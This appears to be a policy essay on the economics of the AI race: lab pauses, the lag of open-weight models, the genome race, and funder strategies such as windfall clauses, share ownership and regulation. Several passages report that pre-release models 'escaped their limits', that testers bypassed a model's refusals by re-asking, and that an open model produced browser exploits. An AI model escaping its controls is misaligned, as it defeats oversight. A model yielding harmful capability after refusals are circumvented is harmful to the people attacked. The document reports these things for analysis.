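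Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers kept releasing models in August and September, so the pauses didn't lead them to hold products back. The releases are almost no help in judging how competitors changed their research, because a model released in September has usually been in development for months. Companies don't publish how much computing power they used for training before, during and after the pauses, which is the data needed to measure a response.

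The pauses were also too short to test the models well. The one that ended on October 1 lasted less than a month. A rival would barely have had time to build a new training cluster or hire a team to exploit it, and one that wanted to slow down in return would have had to decide before knowing how long OpenAI would stop.

Musk backed Amodei's call, posting "Dario is right". But he then said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit harm from use, which is Gans's concern. It would do less to reduce the danger of building AGI in a hurry, since the models that prompted OpenAI's two pauses escaped their limits before their release.

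So far, rivals seem to respond to a pause most often by continuing their own development. The race models predict similar behavior when a company with several competitors pauses briefly and alone.

### How little time a lead buys

A cautious developer in the lead can pause without losing its place if its rivals are far behind. The size of its lead also determines how long it can keep an unrestricted product off the market by refusing to sell one. Downloadable open-weight models limit how long it can do either.

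In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the most capable open model then available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better, using an index that combines many tests of ability. An open model could therefore count as level even if it had probably not quite caught up. If the open model had to have a higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

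The true lag may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. Epoch had earlier found that the lag on the same index averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. So open developers have stayed fairly close to the leaders for more than three years, even as the leaders improved greatly.

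The gap is similar in hacking, where the harm from unrestricted use is easy to see. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated company networks. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the tasks and up to seven months older on the networks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A later estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind.

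Averages can hide a sudden jump by the leaders. Just before GLM-5.2 appeared, two closed models made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those gains. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

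Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI had little need to do this when it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, because the model refused a few tasks and the testers got past those refusals by asking again. A model can also be dangerous without being the best available. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per browser release.

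Delay costs donors much more when the lead is only four months. In the earlier example of a ten-year market, where a follower needed two years to catch up, donors paid 87 for every ten years of unrestricted use they prevented. If the follower needs only four months, the winner earns 0.33 before it has to give its safe product away, and the follower would bid up to 10.53 to be first. Donors have to cover the difference of 10.2 to keep half of users off the unrestricted product for four months, which is about 610 for every ten years of use prevented.

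An open-weight follower is also harder to deter. The threat to price a safe product at zero works only on a rival that needs revenue from selling access, and a developer that gives its model away must expect to benefit in some other way. If both products are free and equally good, everyone in the worked example prefers the unrestricted one. A lasting lead in quality would help, since half of users would choose the safe product if it stayed better by 2. The other half would be the users who most value the lack of restrictions, presumably including most of the people likely to do harm.

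How much of its lead a developer would lose by slowing down depends on why followers stay so close. Some may be learning from the leaders' products, for example by training on their outputs. If so, a leader that slowed down would also slow its followers, and would keep more of its lead than the four-month figure implies. If followers make their own discoveries, a four-month pause would let them catch up.

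AISI describes the months-long gap between closed and open models as preparation time, which defenders with access to the best closed models can use to repair systems before attackers get similar tools. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself from OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

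### The Human Genome Project and Celera

In biology, publicly and charitably funded work did beat a private claim. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA by 2005. Its largest charitable backer was the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that paid for much of the work at the Sanger Centre near Cambridge. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed in Bermuda that their laboratories would put new DNA sequences online within 24 hours, free for anyone to use.

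In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years. Celera planned to sell access to its database and to patent some of the genes it found. Some American politicians publicly asked why taxpayers should keep funding the Human Genome Project, which was slower.

The Wellcome Trust responded within days. It roughly doubled its support for the Sanger Centre's sequencing, to £205 million, so that the centre could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. It also said it was prepared to challenge patents based on DNA sequence alone. The American side of the project then moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. The two efforts announced drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. The public project finished its version in 2003.

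The public project's daily release of sequence data limited what anyone could own. A company can't patent a sequence as new once it is public, although it can still seek a patent on a use it has discovered. Celera also couldn't charge much for information that researchers could get free. But Celera used the public sequence to assemble its own, which the public project had no way to prevent, and Celera's terms kept others from copying what it had added.

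Celera's control over a gene lasted until the public project sequenced the same gene, which took up to two years. Until then, companies had to pay for the data and negotiate licences for products based on it. The economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of these restrictions in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). She compared genes that Celera had held with genes that had been public from the start, looking at later research and at products such as genetic tests. She also followed Celera's genes over time to see what happened when they became public.

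She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%, compared with what would have happened if the genes had always been public. The effect persisted after the restrictions ended.

Williams's estimate could be biased if the public project sequenced the most promising genes first and left Celera with the less promising ones. Following each gene over time reduces this concern, because an unpromising gene would remain unpromising after it became public. Her similar results from several methods also reduce it. Her estimate doesn't settle whether the world would have been better off without Celera, because the company's arrival also pushed the public project to finish sooner.

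AI funders can take encouragement from the fact that a free public good displaced a private claim, gene by gene, and that research benefited. The genome project's funders had advantages that a socially minded AI developer would want. They needed no sales revenue, so competition couldn't bankrupt them. Their threat to give the product away was credible because they had done so daily since before Celera existed. A charity and two governments could also match a company's budget, for far less than a frontier AI developer now spends in a year.

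Even so, they didn't preempt Celera. Venter knew about the Bermuda agreement and started his company anyway, expecting to earn enough before the public project caught up. The project instead competed successfully ex post, the strategy Gans considers hopeless for AGI.

The public project's daily release of gene sequences worked because Celera was selling the same sequences. Researchers who could download a sequence free had no reason to pay for it, and there was no dangerous version for the public project to drive out. A free, safe AI product, by contrast, wins over only those users who don't much want an unrestricted one. A socially minded AI developer also couldn't copy the daily releases that ended a monopoly on the sequence, because publishing an AGI's weights would let anyone remove the restrictions that made it safe.

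The race also did less damage in biology than it might in AI. Both sides rushed out drafts with gaps and errors, and the public project spent the next few years correcting its draft.

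## Other ways to spend the money before AGI arrives

AI funders can't safely copy the genome project's free releases, but they can spend money on changing how other developers behave.

### Making safe products more attractive

Funders could make safe products easier for for-profit developers to supply, as Gans suggests. In the worked example, a lone for-profit developer earns 1 more per potential user by selling both products than by selling only the unrestricted one, so it will spend up to that much on developing the restrictions. If the restrictions cost 1.5, it sells only the unrestricted product, and everyone uses it. Funders who paid for just over a third of the development would cut unrestricted use to half, at a cost of about 1 per use prevented, compared with at least 4 for competing with an established for-profit developer.

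If safety is as cheap as Gans assumes, the for-profit developer already sells both products, and this money achieves nothing. Funders could instead pay for research that stops safe systems from refusing harmless requests. Suppose this makes the safe product worth 1 more to everyone. The developer then raises the price of the safe product to 11 and the price of the unrestricted one to 12.5, and unrestricted use falls from 50% to 37.5%. The developer's earnings rise from 11 to 11.56, so it has no reason to resist.

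Those higher earnings also give for-profit developers more reason to race. The research has to improve the safe product more than the unrestricted one, since an equal improvement to both leaves users' choices unchanged. The research also does little about determined criminals. If all the harm comes from the tenth of users who most value the lack of restrictions, the safe product has to improve by 3.2 before any of them switches.

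Funders can do this without anyone's permission, and developers already do some of it. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to promote the use of safety research across the industry, and expected to share more of that research while publishing less of its other work.

### Sharing discoveries with a rival

A leading developer could offer its rivals something they would lose by racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states that each want to be first to build transformative AI. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce an AI advance, an accident that harms both states, or both. Any advance could turn out to be transformative, after which the winner gains in every period and the loser suffers.

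In the agreement they study, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new advance, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both race. While the agreement holds, the leader is sure to be first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one state is trying out new systems.

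The agreement often works only when the gap is moderate. In one numerical example, the leader has to be exactly two advances ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three ahead, the leader has too little to fear to keep sharing. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the agreement fails at every gap because the leader no longer cares enough about its rival's chance of winning. Agreements also fail if ordinary advances are so valuable that the leader wants to keep them all.

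Stafford and Trager say that such agreements don't require perfect monitoring. They first suppose that the laggard can do research in secret. In some cases it still has no reason to cheat, such as when the breakthrough is probably a long way off or accidents would be very harmful. They then suppose that the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader hands over one advance on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but an unlucky leader may have nothing to hand over when the date comes, and the laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating. In each version, only one side is unable to check on the other. Stafford and Trager still expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

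If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the leader's own progress can undermine the deal. As the leader pulls further ahead, it has less to fear from its rival and eventually stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Sharing works better than paying when ordinary advances come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off, although in some other cases only payments work.

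The closest real example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave states access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had expected the number of nuclear states to grow quickly, but only nine exist today. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because many states also had allies who promised to protect them. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they received civilian nuclear help, but less likely to start a weapons programme if they had signed the treaty.

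A socially minded developer could offer a similar bargain if it reached AGI first. Suppose a for-profit follower would have to spend 0.5 on development to enter the market and expects to earn 1. The leader could let the follower sell the safe product to slightly more than a twentieth of users at a price of 10, which would be worth more than the 0.5 profit from entering. The leader could withdraw this right if the follower released an unrestricted product. But the leader would need to make the same offer to every firm able to enter. Ten such rivals would take more than half of its revenue, and other firms would have a reason to become enough of a threat to get an offer too. Competition authorities also tend to object when rivals divide up a market.

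### Promising to help someone else

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was close to reaching AGI first, and to start assisting it, without asking for anything in return. OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

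The race example suggests that a firm reduces risk more by giving its resources to competitors than by only closing. With three identical firms, the risk of catastrophe is 50%. If one closes and nobody uses its researchers and chips, the risk falls only to 47%. If the other two divide those resources equally, it falls to 20%. If one of them gets everything, that developer can make its own AGI harmless and still outpace the other, and the risk falls to about 7.5%. These figures depend on the example's assumption that safety comes from how much the winner spends on it.

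The promise would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how likely that rival is to succeed. In a close race, when giving way would help most, OpenAI could easily believe it was ahead. Its staff and investors would also have to accept a decision to give way. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, OpenAI's operating agreement put the Charter ahead of profit before the 2025 restructuring. But the agreement couldn't stop employees from leaving for a third company instead of the one OpenAI wanted to help.

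Neither OpenAI nor any rival seems to have claimed publicly that the trigger condition has been met. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, but OpenAI would have to declare its main competitor both trustworthy and likely to succeed.

OpenAI has since put less emphasis on the promise. It mentioned the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Its April 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which it could do while still competing to build AGI. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

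Stafford and Trager suggest that a funder with no developer of its own could threaten to help whichever developer is safest if another one starts cutting corners. If the threat works, the funder never has to spend the money. In the two-team race described earlier, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. A funder that could add 0.3 to that lead would raise the chance to 60%. But the funder needs enough money to affect the race and has to be able to tell which developer is safest.

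### Sharing the prize

Developers would have less reason to cut corners if losing the race hurt them less. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "Windfall Clause", in which firms promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

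If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, firms are competing for less. How much less depends on what they think of the donations. Let d measure how bad a firm considers a donation compared with a disaster, so that d is 0 if the donation is as good as winning the money itself, and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. When every firm has made the promise, enmity falls to

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

times its previous level. If d is 1, the promise has no effect on safety.

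The table shows the two-team race when d is 0.4, the promised share is 80%, the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. The rows where only one team promises go beyond Bova and colleagues' model, in which the promise takes effect only if everyone signs.

| Who promises 80% | Chance that the AI is safe | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Follower only | 30% | 0.30 | 0 |
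| Leader only | 58% | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Both | 100% | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Both teams do best when both promise. A leader would gain even if its rival made no promise, because the leader's promise would make losing matter less to the rival. A socially minded developer that is behind achieves nothing by promising unless the leader promises too.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. Before a clear leader emerges, some version of the clause often guarantees full safety and makes every firm better off. Firms also rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

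These results depend on firms valuing the causes that receive the money. If d were 0.8, the two teams would have to promise 92% of the prize to guarantee safety. The leader's payoff would then be 0.26, less than the 0.30 it expects without the clause, so it would refuse to sign. A funder could help by setting up a recipient that competing firms all respect. Making the winner pay is harder, since a company that controls AGI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

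OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns was the closest real example. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said the cap was partly meant to avoid an incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited value. No competing developer adopted a matching cap before OpenAI dropped its own in 2025. The Anthropic founders' pledge covers at most about a tenth of their company.

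### Charging developers for working together

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a neutral body that would arrange cooperation between developers, who might share computing power, data or discoveries that don't affect their competition with each other. Because cooperation would bring AGI sooner, the body would charge them a fee equal to the expected extra harm and spend it on alignment research. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax.

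Suppose two developers are each worth 100, and cooperating would make each 10% more valuable, a total gain of 20. Finding a suitable project, writing the contract and checking that both sides keep to it would cost them 15 in total if they did it themselves. If the matchmaker does this work and charges 8, each developer gains 6 instead of 2.5. A developer that used the matchmaker once and then bypassed it would save its half of the next fee, but could lose access to later deals.

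The money is meant to shrink Tan's "suicide region", the range of AGI values at which developers deploy even though they expect to be worse off for it. Tan's earlier example assumed a deployment cost of 10 and a loss of 100 to each developer in a catastrophe. In that example, if the loser of the race gets 10% of the value of AGI, the region disappears only once research makes AGI almost 99% likely to be safe. If the loser gets 40%, an 80% chance of safety is enough. Sharing the value of AGI would therefore make the matchmaker's job much easier.

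Kapelko thinks large developers would gain far more from cooperating than they paid in fees, but his own formula casts doubt on this when the possible harm is very large. Suppose alignment research makes AGI safe at a rate of 10% a year, developers expect to do five years of it, and the value of AGI grows by 20% a year. The correct fee then exceeds the developers' entire gain if a catastrophe would cost more than about 1.6 times their combined worth. For two companies worth $3 trillion together, that threshold is about $5 trillion, far less than the cost of a global catastrophe. The companies would refuse to pay, and the fund would receive nothing. A lower fee would attract them but wouldn't cover the harm from speeding up AGI.

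The proposal also fails if too much of the alignment research makes AI more capable. The fund then accelerates the race it is supposed to make safer, and arranging more deals doesn't help. Philanthropists could provide the starting money, but Kapelko argues that finding research without this side effect matters more than the size of their donation.

No such matchmaker exists. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes an attempt at direct cooperation, but testing another company's models requires much less trust than sharing computing power and discoveries with it.

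### Buying shares

Funders could instead invest in for-profit developers and use their shares to influence them. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares in a harmful company with keeping them and voting for change. If most investors care even slightly about the public, voting produces the best outcome for society. Selling achieves this only if everyone cares a lot, because other investors can buy the shares. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, since responsible shareholders would lose the votes.

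A small shareholder loses little by voting responsibly. In the worked example, a lone for-profit developer loses only 1 by withdrawing the unrestricted product. Someone who owns a thousandth of the company loses 0.001 if the vote succeeds, so even slight concern for outsiders is enough to justify voting for withdrawal.

But the leading developers don't put such decisions to an ordinary shareholder vote. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and OpenAI's foundation appoints that company's directors. A funder might therefore gain more influence by negotiating terms before it invests.

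In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (2024), Oehmke and Opp ask when a socially responsible investor changes what a firm does, given that ordinary investors have plenty of money. Buying shares on normal terms achieves nothing, because someone else would have supplied the capital. The responsible investor has to accept a lower return in exchange for cleaner production and judge each investment by what would have happened without its money. It can therefore do more good by investing in a harmful firm that would agree to change than in one that is already clean.

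One option would be to pay a for-profit developer slightly more than 1 to sell only the safe product, as discussed earlier. At $100 per unit and 100 million potential users, that would be about $10 billion. Paying a developer that already sold only the safe product would change nothing, unless it needed the money to win the race. Any other developer could still sell an unrestricted product.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was an attempt to exchange money for influence, although it bought a board seat instead of shares. At the valuation reported in November 2026, 1% of OpenAI would cost $12.5 billion. A funder could recover some or all of that by selling the shares later, so the net cost may be small. But while it held them, it would have a financial interest in OpenAI winning the race.

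### Changing the rules

A law can bind every developer in a country's jurisdiction, including those that refuse to take part in these bargains. Funders could campaign for the kind of liability described earlier, or for licensing, which would require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a powerful model.

A campaign that raised the chance of a common rule by 27 percentage points would reduce expected risk about as much as one company's near-total restraint does in Li Gan's model. One billion dollars would be a very large budget for such a campaign, but it covers only four days of OpenAI's operating costs. Donors have no guarantee of achieving a 27-point increase, and a weak law might reduce the pressure for a better one.

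AI companies have begun asking for such rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that their leaders and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its own commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation, but they hadn't.

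Private agreements to slow AI development are risky under competition law. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of AI would need an exemption from competition law, and Altman had replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

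The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, as Finance.ua reports in *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. They accept that safety may require a pause, but object to private companies arranging one among themselves. Whatever the court decides, the case shows why several of the bargains above might need government permission. Funders could campaign for a narrow exemption letting developers agree on safety measures but not on prices.

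Gans thinks lasting safety points to a global, government-run effort. In his model, one country's project might not be enough because a for-profit developer elsewhere could still sell an unrestricted product. The 2026 model gives some support to cautious public entry, but it doesn't require governments to take over the whole industry. Gans doesn't explain how they would agree to do so. Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, and Chinese state media criticised Amodei's proposal because he wanted to increase America's lead over China.

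In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) prefers that AGI be developed by one or more corporations that people and governments around the world can invest in. The host government would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalise the companies. Charities could buy shares on humanity's behalf. Rival countries could own part of the first AGI, which might make them less willing to race, and powerful investors everywhere would have a reason to defend the arrangement.

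Bostrom's main argument for worldwide share ownership is that it could happen soon, because it resembles the present system and uses familiar property law. A treaty might take too long, and he knows of no government or international body that runs a frontier AI project. He also doubts that a national project would represent people better. Only about 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, and even Harry Truman, as vice president, didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Bostrom compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates 0.96 for an American project owned equally by all Americans, and 0.90–0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

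Wide ownership doesn't remove the problem Gans describes. A single corporation would still earn more by selling both products. If there were several corporations, Bostrom accepts that one might refuse to make a harmful product and another might sell it instead. His proposal therefore depends on governments setting good rules, and he leaves the details of those rules aside. If a government could enforce a ban on unrestricted products everywhere, their use would cause the same amount of harm whether the government or private shareholders owned the developer. Ownership would matter more if the rules were weak, and might also affect who would agree to them.

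The table compares what each route would require from a funder.

| Route | Does it act before AGI exists? | Who must agree | Cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving safe products | The research does, but the benefit comes once AGI is on sale | Nobody, though developers must choose to use the research | Research; about 1 per use prevented in the first example |
| Sharing discoveries | Yes | The leader and every serious rival | Control of a leading developer, plus the advantage it gives away |
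| Assisting another project | Yes | The developer giving way, its staff and investors, and the project it helps | Little until the trigger, then most of the developer's value |
| Threatening to help the safest developer | Yes | Nobody in advance | A large reserve, unspent if the threat works |
| Sharing the prize | Firms promise before and pay afterwards | All competitors, or at least the leader | Organising the agreement; a developer also gives up its promised share |
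| Matchmaker | Yes | At least two developers | Starting money |
| Voting shares | Yes, and afterwards | Holders of most of the votes | The price of the shares, partly or wholly recoverable |
| Investing on condition | Yes | The developer and its existing owners | Just over 1 per potential user in the worked example |
| Liability or licensing | Yes, and afterwards | Governments of the countries where developers work or sell | A campaign that may fail |
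| Global public project | Yes | Every government able to host a serious competitor | A campaign that may fail; taxpayers fund the project |
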